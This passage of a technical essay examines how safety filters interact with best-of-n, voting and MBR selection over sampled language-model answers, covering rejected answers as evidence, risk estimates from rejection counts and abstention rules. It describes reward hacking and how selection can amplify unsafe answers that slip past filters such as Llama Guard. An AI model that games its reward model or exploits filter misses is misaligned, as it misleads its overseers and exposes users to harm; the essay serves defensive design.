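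Elhassan and colleagues then built a safety-adjusted ranking of models. They reversed any vote in which the clinician had rated the preferred answer lower for harmlessness or accuracy, and refitted the Bradley–Terry model. A best-of-n designer who wants to rank the surviving answers by quality shouldn't make a similar change by recording every match of a rejected answer as a loss. The rejected answer C would then lose to both survivors, A and B, and its results would contain no information about which of them is better.

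### Other ways the evidence can mislead

If the removed answer, C, loses nearly every comparison, those comparisons provide little information about how the other answers rank. The variance formula reflects this, because p × (1 − p) is small when p is close to 1. If A and B each beat C 95% of the time, keeping C cuts the variance of the A–B estimate by about 9%, compared with 33% when all three are evenly matched. If C never wins, the fit pushes its strength towards zero and its comparisons stop affecting the estimate.

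Very strong opponents are just as uninformative. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* tested 22 models as the fixed opponent for ranking the others. On about 500 of 750 prompts, the strongest model, o3, beat every other model, so those results couldn't help rank the rest. Mid-ranked models made better opponents. The study ranked models over many prompts, but the same problem could arise for a single prompt if an unsafe answer complies so fully that it beats every answer that passed the filter.

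**Near-copies.** In the earlier clone example, B2 was a copy of B with an unsafe last paragraph. A beat both B and B2 66% of the time, while B always beat B2. Because B beat B2 more often than A did, B2's results are indirect evidence that B is much better than A, even though A usually beats B. The judge always picks B over B2 only because the comparison is so easy, but the Bradley–Terry model treats that consistency as a large difference in quality.

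Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) argue in *RLHF and IIA* that near-copies are the main reason preferences over text don't fit models of this type. They consider the problem mild when people choose between two answers but serious when they choose from a longer list. In one experiment, each list had one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. The resulting reward model gave GPT-3.5's answers higher scores even when a large majority preferred GPT-4's. If 70% of people prefer GPT-4's style and split their votes evenly among its three answers, each gets about 23%, compared with 30% for the GPT-3.5 answer. A system that keeps removed answers as evidence should therefore fit its ratings to pairwise verdicts.

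**Cycles.** A Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a single strength, so it can't represent a cycle. In the opening example, B beats A directly, but A beats C and C beats B, which is indirect evidence for A. With one verdict per pair, the direct and indirect evidence cancel, and the model rates all three answers equally. That is reasonable if the answers are evenly matched and the cycle arose by chance. But if the judge would give the same verdicts every time, it prefers B to A, and including C hides that preference. The tests of transitivity found that cycles among real judges are uncommon but not negligible.

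The judge might misread C, the removed answer, only when A is beside it, perhaps because A discusses the same point and draws attention to a mistake. More comparisons between A and C won't correct this error. Several removed answers would help if the judge made unrelated errors on each, but a filter often rejects answers for the same reason. Six answers with the same unsafe passage may be little more useful than one, and the 2/(2 + k) formula would then overstate their value.

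### Fit all the comparisons, then choose a survivor

A system can use this evidence without risk of returning a removed answer. The filter marks the answers it rejects as ineligible instead of deleting them. The system then fits one Bradley–Terry model to all the comparisons and picks the highest-rated eligible answer.

When the judge compares every pair equally often, the system can rank the answers just by counting wins, including wins over removed answers. If the judge compares some pairs more often than others, the system has to fit the full model.

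That fit can fail when an answer wins or loses all its comparisons. Han and colleagues cite a classic result that finite strengths exist only if, for every way of splitting the candidates into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. An undefeated answer breaks this condition, and there will often be one when each pair gets only one verdict. A common remedy is to add a small fraction of a win to each side of every comparison.

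Designers can keep C's results but give them less weight. Davies and Galla explain that network meta-analysis often adds extra variance to each trial to allow for real differences between trials. A designer could do the same for indirect evidence from removed answers, basing the added variance on the typical gap measured over many prompts. In the worked example, adding a variance of 1 to the indirect estimate cuts its weight from 21% to 10%. A and B are then almost exactly level, and any larger added variance would put B ahead.

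### Spending the calls on survivors instead

If the filter can run first, the system could use the calls meant for C to compare A with B again. Mills and colleagues note that, under simple assumptions, an indirect estimate needs four times as many trials as a direct one to be equally precise. The same ratio applies here if the answers are evenly matched and the verdicts are independent. Comparing C with A and B reduces the variance of the estimate between A and B to two thirds of its original value, while using the same calls to compare A with B directly reduces it to one third.

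The table gives the corresponding figures for a pool of sixteen evenly matched answers. Each percentage is the variance left when comparing two survivors, relative to the variance with one comparison per pair of survivors and no other comparisons.

| Survivors | Extra calls needed to include removed answers | Variance left if those calls include removed answers | Variance left if those calls go to survivors |
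|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 54 | 75% | 55% |
| 8 | 92 | 50% | 23% |
| 2 | 119 | 12.5% | 0.8% |

The assumption of independent verdicts fails in the last row. If the judge always gives the same verdict on a pair, the second call on that pair adds no information, while a comparison with C at least covers a new pair.

Suppose answers A, B and C are evenly matched, and the filter has removed C. The judge has a fixed error on each pair, which repetition can't reduce, and the errors on different pairs are independent with variance τ². The initial comparisons of A with B have a sampling variance of v, and the system has twice as many calls left. If it uses them to compare C equally often with A and B, the estimated difference between A and B has a variance of 2(τ² + v)/3. If it uses them to compare A with B again, the variance is τ² + v/3. The two variances are equal when τ² = v.

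With 20 initial comparisons, v is 0.2, so the break-even error is about 0.45 in log-odds, enough to turn an even match into 61% to 39%. Comparisons with C are the better use of the calls if the judge's fixed errors are typically larger than that and are no worse for C than for other answers. Before running them, a designer could get new direct evidence by swapping the order of A and B or asking a different judge model.

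The choice is simpler when the comparisons already exist, for example because a slow safety check ran alongside the tournament or a human reviewer rejected an answer after the judge had finished. Using C's results then takes almost no extra computation, so the choice depends only on whether they are reliable enough.

When a reward model scores each answer separately, removed answers don't help rank the rest. If A scores 7, B scores 6 and the removed answer C scores 2, A leads C by 5 and B leads C by 4, so comparing A and B through C puts A ahead by 1. Comparing them directly gives the same result, because C's score cancels out, along with any error in it.

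## Should a removed answer keep its vote?

A removed answer should keep its vote if the filter rejected it for a reason unrelated to whether its result is correct. In self-consistency, deleting a solution also deletes its vote for the final answer it reaches. A system can avoid this by counting votes from all the samples, including the removed ones, and then returning a sample that passed the filter and reaches the winning answer.

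### What may win and what may vote

Minimum Bayes risk decoding, or MBR, extends voting to answers that a program can't match exactly, such as translations and summaries. It picks the candidate that is most similar, on average, to a set of samples from the model, because an answer that resembles many others is less likely to be a fluke. Researchers in speech recognition and translation have used the method since the 1990s.

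Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *It's MBR All the Way Down*, write the rule with two sets. The hypothesis set H contains the answers the system may return, and the evidence set E contains the answers it compares them with. Each hypothesis h gets the score

score(h) = (1/|E|) × Σ G(h, e), summed over every e in E

and the system returns the hypothesis with the highest score. Here |E| is the number of answers in E, and G(h, e) measures how similar h and e are, for example by counting the words they share.

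Self-consistency is the special case where G is 1 if two solutions reach the same final answer and 0 if they don't. If five of the ten solutions in E reach 12, every solution in H that reaches 12 scores 0.5, which is the share of the vote for 12. Bertsch and colleagues also show that range voting, in which every voter scores every candidate, follows the same formula. The solutions in H are the candidates and those in E are the voters.

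A safety filter must remove a rejected answer from H but can leave it in E. According to *Efficient Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding using Low-Rank Matrix Completion Algorithms* (2024), the same set of samples usually serves as both H and E, so a filter that runs before selection removes rejected answers from both.

Bertsch and colleagues argue that the evidence should be a large and representative sample of what the model writes, while the hypotheses should include only good answers. They tested this on news summaries, using 30 ordinary samples as evidence and 30 less random ones as hypotheses. With a similarity measure called BEER, the chosen summaries scored 46.3 for word overlap with human summaries, compared with 43.2 for beam search, a standard method that looks for high-probability text. An earlier study with the same model, data and measure used its evidence, plus some other outputs, as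 hypotheses and did worse than beam search. Bertsch and colleagues think the choice of hypotheses probably explains the difference.

Published methods differ on whether a removed answer keeps its vote. In Bertsch and colleagues' list, coarse-to-fine MBR filters only the hypotheses, so removed answers still vote, while Complex SC, a variant of self-consistency, also filters the set of answers that vote. These filters select for quality, so they don't settle what a safety filter should do.

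*Faster Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding with Confidence-based Pruning* (Cheng and Vlachos, 2023) describes an algorithm that starts with about 256 possible translations of a sentence and 8 or 16 references, the paper's term for the evidence. In each round, the algorithm deletes translations that are unlikely to win, then doubles the number of references, up to 256. It never deletes a reference. The references are sampled separately from the translations, so a deleted translation's text counts as evidence only if the model also happens to produce it as a reference.

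Deleting hypotheses this way barely lowered translation scores. For translation from English to Estonian, the more aggressive of two settings made 3.5% as many comparisons as the standard method and scored 82.74 instead of 82.75. A safety system could likewise draw separate samples to use only as evidence, but reusing the removed answers takes less compute because the system has already generated them.

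Losing evidence may worsen the choice of answer in two ways. *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves an upper limit on how far the chosen answer falls short of the best one, for a certain class of similarity measures. The main part of this limit that depends on the number of pieces of evidence, n, is proportional to 1/√n, so a filter that removes half the evidence raises that part by about 41%. Another part grows with the distance between what the model writes and what people would write. Removing answers at random doesn't change that distance, but a selective filter can increase it by removing good evidence or reduce it by removing bad evidence.

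### An example with ten samples

Suppose a system samples ten solutions to a maths problem. Five reach 12, four reach 15 and one reaches another answer. The filter then removes two of the solutions that reach 12 because each contains an insult in its working.

| Votes counted | 12 | 15 | Other | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors only | 3 | 4 | 1 | 15 |
| Whole pool | 5 | 4 | 1 | 12 |

If the system counts the whole pool, it returns one of the three surviving solutions that reach 12, so the user never sees the insults. The system only needs to keep the number that each removed solution reached, not its text.

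If a filter removed two of these ten solutions at random, and the system broke ties at random, the winner would change from 12 to 15 about 28% of the time. Of the 45 possible pairs, 10 consist of two solutions that reach 12, and removing any of those pairs makes 15 win. Removing any of another 5 pairs leaves a 4–4 tie, which 15 wins half the time.

The average loss of accuracy is much smaller, because a 5–4 vote is weak evidence. Suppose the correct answer is 12, and the model gives 12 half the time and 15 in 40% of samples, with the remaining answers all different. A vote over ten samples is then right about 63% of the time, compared with about 62% for a vote over eight. If the filter's rejections are random, the designer could replace the lost votes by drawing more samples.

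More samples won't help if the filter rejects one answer's solutions more often than another's. For example, the usual method of reaching 12 might involve a phrase that triggers the filter. With the same probabilities, 12 stays ahead in a large pool only if the filter accepts solutions that reach 12 more than 80% as often as those that reach 15. If it accepts 70% of the solutions that reach 12 and all of those that reach 15, the wrong answer leads by 40 to 35, and a larger pool makes it more likely to win. Counting the removed votes corrects this, because the filter then has no effect on the count.

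Keeping the votes restores the model's most common answer, which may be wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting made small models less accurate on most of the hard science problems it studied. If a model's most likely answer is wrong, more samples only add votes for it. Neither the level of agreement among samples nor the model's uncertainty about each next word reliably identified the problems where voting would help.

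The filter might also remove every solution that reaches the winning answer. If nine of ten solutions reach 12 and the filter rejects all nine, the only one left might reach 15. The second-best essay is often a reasonable substitute for the best, but 15 contradicts the answer that nine solutions support, so the system shouldn't present it. The system could sample again to look for an acceptable solution that reaches 12, or it could abstain.

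### When the vote should go too

Now suppose the problem is to work out how many tablets a patient can take over three days when the label's limit is four a day. The right answer is 12. Five solutions reach 15 by assuming five tablets a day, four reach 12, and one reaches something else. The filter removes two of the solutions that reach 15 because they recommend an overdose, so 12 wins 4–3. If the removed solutions still counted, 15 would win 5–4, even though the same mistake made them both unsafe and wrong.

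Li and Li (2026), in *From Discovery to Decision*, identify a kind of filter that can delete votes without ever making a correct winner lose. It tests a necessary condition for correctness, meaning a condition that every correct answer meets. For instance, if a problem asks how many players turned up, and they formed teams of four with nobody left over, the answer must be a multiple of four. A filter can then delete every vote for 15. The proof takes three steps:

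1. The correct answer meets the condition, so it keeps all its votes.
2. No wrong answer gains any votes.
3. If the correct answer was ahead before filtering, it is therefore still ahead afterwards.

The filter doesn't need access to the correct answer, and it can let through wrong answers such as 16. The proof also doesn't require the samples to be independent.

Li and Li tested such a filter on sorting lists of sixteen words. The filter checked that each response contained the same words as the original list, each the same number of times, but didn't check their order. On 384 new lists, with sixteen responses per list from the small open model Qwen3.5-4B, filtering raised the accuracy of the vote from 74.2% to 92.2%. It corrected the result for 69 lists and, as the proof guarantees, didn't make any correct result wrong. It removed 85% of the wrong votes.

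Most safety filters don't meet this condition, because a correct solution can be unsafe. It may contain an insult or someone's private details, or the correct answer itself may be dangerous. The filter can then remove votes for the correct answer, and the first step of the proof fails. Li and Li note that their guarantee doesn't cover a learned filter that can reject a correct answer. The tablet filter would meet the condition if it rejected only totals above the label's limit, but a general safety model that checks the whole solution may also reject a correct total because of how the solution discusses overdoses.

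The sorting filter also checks only the final answer, so it treats all solutions with the same answer alike. A safety filter usually checks the working too, so it can reject two solutions that reach 12 and accept three others that also reach 12. If a safety filter rejects only some of the solutions that reach an answer, the designer has reason to suspect that it was responding to their wording, though it may have missed the same mistake in the solutions it accepted.

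### Filters that estimate correctness

Some filters use a signal that is related to correctness but is not a strict test of it. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, sampled 512 solutions per problem and measured how confident the model was in the words it chose near the end of each. They kept only the most confident solutions and weighted each vote by confidence. The table shows accuracy on HMMT 2025, a mathematics competition.

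| Model | All votes, equal weight | Most confident 90% | Most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | 69.6% | 69.9% | 83.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

Deleting 90% of the votes helped the weaker model a great deal but hurt the stronger one. Fu and colleagues warn that relying on so few solutions can lead to a wrong result if the model has high confidence in a wrong answer.

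*Adapter Thickets* (2026) tested a similar filter on four sets of samples and chose how many votes to keep by checking results on other problems. Filtering raised accuracy by about half a percentage point in three sets and made no difference in the fourth, where the solutions tended to contain the same mistakes. In all four, correct solutions typically had higher confidence than wrong ones. A safety filter's verdict will often be less closely related to correctness than confidence was, so a designer shouldn't assume that deleting the rejected votes improves accuracy.

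Filter-Vote, an early method of this type, uses a language model to judge correctness directly. *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) tested it with GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice questions. The filter read each answer with its explanation and removed those it judged wrong, and the system voted among the rest. If the filter rejected every answer, the system voted among all the original answers.

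That fallback is reasonable when the filter judges correctness. A filter that rejects every answer gives the system no way to choose between them, and a guess on a multiple-choice test usually does no harm. Li and Li have a stronger reason for allowing the same fallback with their filter. If no answer meets a necessary condition, none is correct, so the fallback can't replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

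With a safety filter, the fallback would return an answer that the filter had rejected, most often on the riskiest prompts. A safety system can go back to the whole pool to count votes, but it should return only an answer that passed the filter, or nothing if none did.

### Selectors that combine votes with rewards

In weighted best-of-n, the system adds up the rewards of all the solutions that reach each final answer and picks the answer with the highest total. In the earlier example, two of the ten samples contain insults. If the reward model gives 0.6 to each solution that reaches 12 and 0.5 to each that reaches 15, then 15 wins by 2.0 to 1.8 when the removed solutions don't count, and 12 wins by 3.0 to 2.0 when they do.

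A reward model may give solutions lower scores for rudeness as well as for mistakes. If it gives the two insulting solutions only 0.05 each, the total for the answer 12 is 1.9, and 15 wins even though the system has kept every vote. The designer can avoid this by using a reward that measures only correctness, or by giving removed solutions the average reward of survivors with the same final answer.

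Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025), in *Majority of the Bests*, combine rewards and votes differently. Their method draws thousands of small random groups from the pool, allowing repeats, and picks the highest-reward solution in each. It then returns the most common final answer among those solutions. This beat ordinary best-of-n in 25 of 30 combinations of model, reward model and benchmark.

A single removed solution can have a large influence under this method. If the pool has sixteen solutions and each group has four, the solution with the highest reward appears in about 23% of the groups and wins all of them. In an ordinary vote, it would have one vote in sixteen, or about 6%. The designer therefore needs more confidence in a high-scoring removed solution before including it, especially if the reward model may have overrated it.

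Regularised best-of-n brings a similar issue to open-ended answers. It is a response to reward hacking, where an answer gets a high score by exploiting the reward model's mistakes. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment in which a quarter of the preference labels were wrong and best-of-n got worse once n exceeded 16. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2025), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, address this by ranking each answer on

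reward + β × average similarity to the pool

where β sets the weight of similarity. If β is 0, this is ordinary best-of-n, and as β grows without limit it becomes MBR. An answer with a suspiciously high reward now loses ground if it looks unlike everything else the model wrote. Jinnai and colleagues tested the method with up to 128 samples per prompt, and it did better than both best-of-n and MBR in a wide range of settings.

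The reward doesn't depend on the other answers, but the similarity term does, so removing answers can change the winner. Suppose answers A and B pass the filter and C and D don't. A has a similarity of 0.9 to both C and D, and B has a similarity of 0.4 to each of the other three answers. The formula also includes each answer's similarity to itself, which is 1, and β is 1.

| Survivor | Reward | Similarity to whole pool | Total | Similarity to survivors | Total |
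|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.40 | 0.70 | 1.30 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.55 | 1.25 | 0.70 | 1.40 |

A wins if C and D count as evidence, and B wins if they don't. When only two answers survive, the similarity term gives both the same score, because A is as similar to B as B is to A. The system then chooses on reward alone and loses its protection against reward hacking.

But keeping C and D could be worse. If they contain dangerous instructions, A may resemble them because it nearly gives the same instructions, and the similarity term would reward that resemblance. Jinnai and colleagues prove that this term measures how close an answer is to the model's own samples. If the model mostly writes unsafe answers to a prompt, counting all of them favours the surviving answer that most resembles an unsafe one. Self-consistency avoids this because it compares only final answers, so two solutions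 can agree on 12 whatever else they contain. For open-ended text, removed answers are safer evidence if the system compares specific claims instead of whole texts.

Some other ways of discouraging unusual answers don't depend on the rest of the pool. One version of regularised best-of-n uses the model's probability for each answer, which stays the same when the filter removes others. Jinnai and colleagues found that in most cases this version didn't improve on ordinary best-of-n. More recently, Sriraman and Block proposed another penalty on answers that the model is unlikely to write, and proved that performance with this penalty doesn't decline as the pool grows. They also proved that ordinary best-of-n is optimal for winning pairwise comparisons if the designer chooses n well and the reward model is accurate enough on typical answers. A designer who is unsure about using removed answers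 as evidence may therefore be able to leave out the similarity term.

### Does the reason for removal bear on the result?

To decide whether a removed solution should keep its vote, a designer can ask if the reason for removing it has anything to do with whether its final answer is right.

| Reason for removal | Does it bear on the result? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| An insult in the working | No | Keep the vote |
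| A dose above the label's limit | Yes, the same mistake makes the total wrong | Drop the vote |
| A correct answer that is dangerous to reveal | No | Keep the vote, and don't return a rival answer in its place |

Many filters return only a score, so the designer may not know why the filter removed a solution. Engineers can run the system on problems with known answers and compare how often removed and surviving solutions are right. They should compare solutions to the same problem, because if the filter rejects more solutions on hard problems, removed solutions will be wrong more often overall, even if removed and surviving solutions to any given problem are equally likely to be right.

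The results may support giving a removed solution part of a vote. The log(p / (1 − p)) weighting for judges also works for solutions when there are only two possible answers and the solutions make independent mistakes. If surviving solutions are right 60% of the time and removed ones 55%, a removed solution should get about half a vote, and if removed ones are right only 50% of the time, it should get none. With more possible answers, a solution that is right less than half the time can still be useful evidence, as long as wrong solutions don't tend to agree.

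How much the wrong solutions agree can matter more than how many there are. In an example from *Which Answers Agree?* (2026), a system draws nine solutions at random from a pool of 20, of which eight are correct, and takes a vote. The vote is right 20.5% of the time if the other twelve all reach the same wrong answer, and 97.8% of the time if they all reach different wrong answers. Engineers who want to test the effect of removed votes should therefore save each removed solution's final answer, because they can't recount the vote from a record of how many were right or wrong.

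## What do the removals say about the prompt and the answers that remain?

If a filter removes many of the answers in a pool, the prompt probably tends to draw unsafe answers from the model, so each remaining answer is more likely to be unsafe too. This holds even when a reward model scores every answer separately and removed answers can't help rank the rest. The removals matter mainly for deciding whether to return any of the remaining answers, and less for choosing which one. They are also weaker evidence than a simple calculation suggests, because a filter tends to repeat its mistakes on the same prompt.

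### Menus that carry information

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that we can't judge whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. In particular, a chooser who learns something from the menu can sensibly violate property alpha by rejecting an option they would have chosen before other options were removed.

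*Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu, 2009) retells one of his examples. A man invites a woman he met a few hours ago to have coffee, and she accepts instead of going home. He then mentions that they could also smoke marijuana together. She turns down both offers and goes home. She picked "home" from the longer menu but not from the shorter one, which breaks property alpha. Her choice is still easy to understand, because the extra offer changed her opinion of the man and she cares about whom she has coffee with.

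In an older example, from Luce and Raiffa in 1957, a diner chooses between steak and fish. He orders fish because he doesn't trust an indifferent restaurant to cook steak. The waiter then says that frog's legs and fried snails are also available. In the diner's experience, only good restaurants serve those dishes, so he switches to steak.

A filtered pool resembles these menus because one model wrote every answer in it, just as one kitchen cooks every dish. In the coffee example, the new information counted against everything the man offered, so going home became the best option. The equivalent for an AI system is to abstain. In the restaurant, the information changed the ranking of the dishes, because steak depends more on the cook than fish does. Removed answers could likewise change the ranking of two remaining answers if one would do much more harm than the other when the prompt is risky.

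Bhattacharyya and colleagues distinguish both examples from cases where the chooser's criterion itself depends on the menu. A polite guest takes a pear when the tray holds only one apple, but would take an apple if there were two. The guest's rule against taking the last apple depends on what else is on the tray, while what makes a steak good doesn't depend on what else the restaurant serves. Similarly, whether an answer is safe doesn't depend on what else the model wrote. Removals therefore matter only as information about whether an answer is safe, and a designer can ask how much information they carry.

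### Estimating the risk from the number of rejections

Suppose 5% of prompts are risky and the rest are ordinary. The filter catches 90% of unsafe answers and wrongly rejects 5% of safe ones.

| | Ordinary prompt | Risky prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are unsafe | 2% | 70% |
| Answers the filter rejects | 6.7% | 64.5% |
| Survivors that are unsafe | 0.2% | 19.7% |

With the same filter, the share of unsafe answers among those that remain differs greatly between the two kinds of prompt. Of 100 answers to a risky prompt, 70 are unsafe and 30 are safe. The filter passes seven of the unsafe answers and 28.5 of the safe ones, so about 20% of the remaining answers are unsafe.

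The system doesn't know which kind of prompt it has, but it can work out the odds from the rejections. Before filtering, the odds that the prompt is risky are 1 to 19. Each rejection multiplies them by 64.5/6.7, or about 9.6, and each acceptance multiplies them by 35.5/93.3, or about 0.38. If the filter rejects four answers out of ten, the combined factor is 9.6⁴ × 0.38⁶, or about 26. The odds are now 26 to 19, which is a probability of 58%. A survivor's chance of being unsafe is then a weighted average of the two rates in the table:

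0.58 × 19.7% + 0.42 × 0.2% ≈ 11.5%

| Rejected out of ten | Chance that the prompt is risky | Chance that a survivor is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 5% | 1.2% |
| 4 | 58% | 11.5% |
| 5 | 97% | 19% |

Three rejections leave the chance of a risky prompt where it started, and two more make it almost certain.

A check on the prompt alone may not be able to replace the removals, even if it takes less computation. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) covers about 42,000 answers from seven models to 6,000 prompts. Although 53% of the prompts were labeled malicious, only 8.5% (509) drew a harmful answer from any model. Which models failed also varied a lot. All three models from Google's Gemma family failed on 43 prompts that every other family handled safely. A label on the prompt can't predict which models will fail, whereas the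 removed answers come from the same model that wrote the remaining ones.

The same data support the idea that harmful answers cluster on certain prompts. About 3.7% of the answers were harmful. If those had been spread over the prompts at random, nearly 1,400 prompts would have had at least one harmful answer.

### When the filter repeats its mistakes

The calculation assumes that the ten verdicts are independent once the kind of prompt is known. In practice, whatever made the filter misjudge one answer is often present in the others.

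Suppose another 5% of prompts are harmless but sound alarming, such as a question about choking an opponent in judo, leaving 90% ordinary. Only 2% of the answers to these alarming-sounding prompts are unsafe, but the filter rejects 40% of the safe ones because of their vocabulary. If the filter rejects four of ten answers to a prompt, that prompt is now most likely to be one of these. The chance that it is risky falls from 58% to 19%, and the chance that a surviving answer is unsafe falls from 11.5% to about 4%.

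If a filter repeatedly misses unsafe answers to the same prompt, the original result can reverse, so that more rejections mean safer survivors. In the example with two kinds of prompt, the filter might miss every unsafe answer on one risky prompt in ten and catch them all on the other nine. It would still catch 90% of unsafe answers on risky prompts, as before. But four rejections would now show that the filter detects the danger, if there is any, and a survivor's chance of being unsafe would be only about 0.15%. With no rejections, the chance would be about 0.9%, because the pool might come from a prompt whose danger the filter misses. Real filters presumably fall somewhere between this case and the original one.

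The risk also depends on whether a surviving answer complies or refuses. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often models switched between refusing and complying when given the same prompt several times. They refused most of the prompts consistently, but at a temperature of 1.0, a common setting for sampling randomness, 12% to 24% of prompts got both responses, depending on the model. (Some of the switches were errors by the judge that labelled the responses.) On a borderline prompt like these, the filter may remove the answers that comply and keep the refusals, which are safe. A complying answer that survives is then more likely to be unsafe than the average survivor. If every safe answer to a risky prompt is a refusal and the filter rejects four answers out of ten, a complying survivor has about a 21% chance of being unsafe, compared with 11.5% for survivors in general. A reward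 model trained to favour helpfulness may well pick that survivor over the refusals.

Engineers can group past pools by the number of rejections and have people or a stronger model check a sample of survivors from each group. They can then use the measured rates instead of the table above, without guessing how the filter's errors are related. The rates will apply only to the temperature used for those pools, since changing the temperature changes how varied the answers are.

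### Safety hacking

The percentages so far apply to a remaining answer picked at random, but best-of-n picks the one with the highest reward. Wachi and colleagues split the resulting risk into two stages. In the first, contamination, some unsafe answers pass the filter. In the second, amplification, the selector may pick those answers more often than random choice would.

Their main result limits how likely the system is to return an unsafe answer. For any reward level t, let s be the chance that a single sample is safe, passes the filter and gets a reward above t. Let u be the same chance for an unsafe sample. With n samples,

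(1 − s)ⁿ − (1 − s − u)ⁿ ≤ P(the system returns an unsafe answer) ≤ 1 − (1 − u)ⁿ + (1 − s − u)ⁿ

The left side is the chance that at least one remaining unsafe answer scores above t and no remaining safe answer does, in which case an unsafe answer must be picked. The right side is 1 minus the chance that at least one remaining safe answer scores above t and no remaining unsafe answer does, in which case a safe answer must be picked. The two sides can use different values of t, so trying many values for each gives the tightest limits.

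Suppose no safe answer scores above some level, but 1% of samples are unsafe, pass the filter and score above that level. The left side becomes 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 15% for 16 samples, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500. As the pool grows, the result depends on whether safe or unsafe survivors are more common among the very highest rewards. If unsafe ones are more common there, the chance of returning one approaches 100%.

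This can happen even when the filter and the reward model are both accurate on average. In one of the paper's constructions, the model writes only two answers. The unsafe one is rare, but it passes the filter and scores slightly higher than the safe one. If it appears once in 1,000 samples, the filter and the reward model have tiny average errors, yet the system would return the unsafe answer 95% of the time from a pool of 3,000 samples, compared with 1.6% from a pool of sixteen.

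To measure the effect with real models, Wachi and colleagues took 714 test prompts from three collections of harmful requests and sampled 256 answers to each from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Llama Guard 3, a safety model from Meta, filtered the answers. A reward model called Beaver ranked those that remained, and a separate classifier checked whether the returned answer was unsafe. The researchers then ranked the same remaining answers with another reward model, Skywork.

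| Reward model | Unsafe answers returned, n = 1 | Unsafe answers returned, n = 256 | No safe survivor available | Unsafe survivor outscored all safe ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |

The last two columns divide the rate at n = 256 between its two causes, and any mismatch in the total is due to rounding. All rates exclude prompts where the system abstained. Changing only the reward model nearly halved the rate, even though the filter passed exactly the same answers. So sampling more answers can make the result safer or less safe, and the filter's accuracy alone doesn't determine which.

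With a different filter (Google's ShieldGemma) and the Beaver reward model, the rate rose from 12.1% to 14.8%. Over the same range, abstentions fell from 14.2% to 1.3%, so counting them as safe outcomes would make the rise steeper. All the prompts were requests for something harmful, so the rates would be much lower in ordinary use.

Wachi and colleagues also prove a limit that involves the share of answers the filter accepts. Call that share q, the filter's threshold b, and the average squared error of its scores e². An unsafe answer should score 0, so one that passes adds at least b² to the squared error. Unsafe answers that pass can therefore make up at most e²/b² of all samples. Dividing by q gives the limit for survivors:

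share of survivors that are unsafe ≤ e² / (b² × q)

If b is 0.95 and e² is 0.01, at most 1.2% of the remaining answers are unsafe when the filter accepts 90% of answers, and at most 5.5% are unsafe when it accepts 20%. These limits hold for any mix of prompts, whether or not the filter's verdicts are independent. The actual share may be lower, and a filter that accepts 20% of answers may have removed every unsafe one.

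### What a system can do without reranking

A system can use the number of removals without reranking the remaining answers. The most direct way is to abstain when too many answers are removed. Suppose an unsafe answer does ten times as much harm as a safe answer does good, and abstaining does neither. Returning an answer is then worthwhile only if its chance of being unsafe is below 1/11, or about 9%. In the original example, the system should return an answer after three removals and abstain after four.

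Under that rule, the system would abstain on 97% of risky prompts and 0.3% of ordinary ones. A system that abstains only when the filter rejects all ten answers would abstain on 1.2% of risky prompts. If both otherwise return a random surviving answer, the first gives about two unsafe answers per 1,000 prompts and the second about twelve. If a system instead returns the surviving answer with the highest reward, the designer should use the measured risk of that answer, which can be higher or lower than average, as in the Beaver and Skywork results.

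*BOKBO* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026) tested abstention in simulated robots that sample eight possible actions and carry out the one with the highest score. Without abstention, 8.6% of the actions carried out broke a safety limit, usually one on force. The researchers trained a model to predict such violations and had the robots do nothing when the predicted risk was too high. The robots still acted 80% of the time, and the violation rate fell to 3.1%.

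How much the eight actions differed from one another is easier to compute, but it was useless as a signal when the differences came from random noise added to the actions. It had a correlation of 0.98 with the amount of noise and almost none with violations. It became somewhat informative when the differences came from sampling the model's own output, which is how language models produce different answers. The number of rejections is a more direct signal than disagreement, but a designer should still check that it predicts unsafe answers among those that pass the filter before relying on it.

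Resampling, or drawing more answers when few survive the filter, works well when the goal is a correct answer. *SAFER* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2025) uses questions with known answers to find how many samples a model needs to include an acceptable one at a chosen level of reliability, and its system abstains if the maximum number isn't enough. With safety, every extra sample is also another chance for an unsafe answer to pass. In the example, 7% of samples on a risky prompt are unsafe and pass the filter. A pool of ten has a 52% chance of containing at least one of these, and a second batch of ten raises that to 77%. Resampling makes more sense if the system also changes the instructions, for instance by asking the model to avoid whatever triggered the filter, and then judges the new pool by that pool's own rejections.

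**Stricter checks.** The system can raise the filter's threshold when it has rejected many answers, or run a second filter on the survivor it is about to return. If the second filter is as accurate as the first and makes unrelated mistakes, a survivor with an 11.5% chance of being unsafe after the first filter has a 1.3% chance after passing the second. Two filters trained on similar data will miss some of the same unsafe answers, so the real improvement would be smaller.

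The system could search less aggressively by picking at random from the answers that pass the filter, or by ranking only a few of them. This limits how much selection amplifies the filter's misses. Wachi and colleagues propose a method between random choice and best-of-n, in which a higher reward raises an answer's chance of selection only up to a limit. In a simulation where unsafe answers that passed the filter sometimes got extremely high rewards, best-of-n with 8,192 samples returned an unsafe answer almost every time, while the new method did so about 1.5% of the time. But searching less is a mistake when the reward model already prefers safe answers. With the Skywork reward model and 256 samples, the new method returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for best-of-n.

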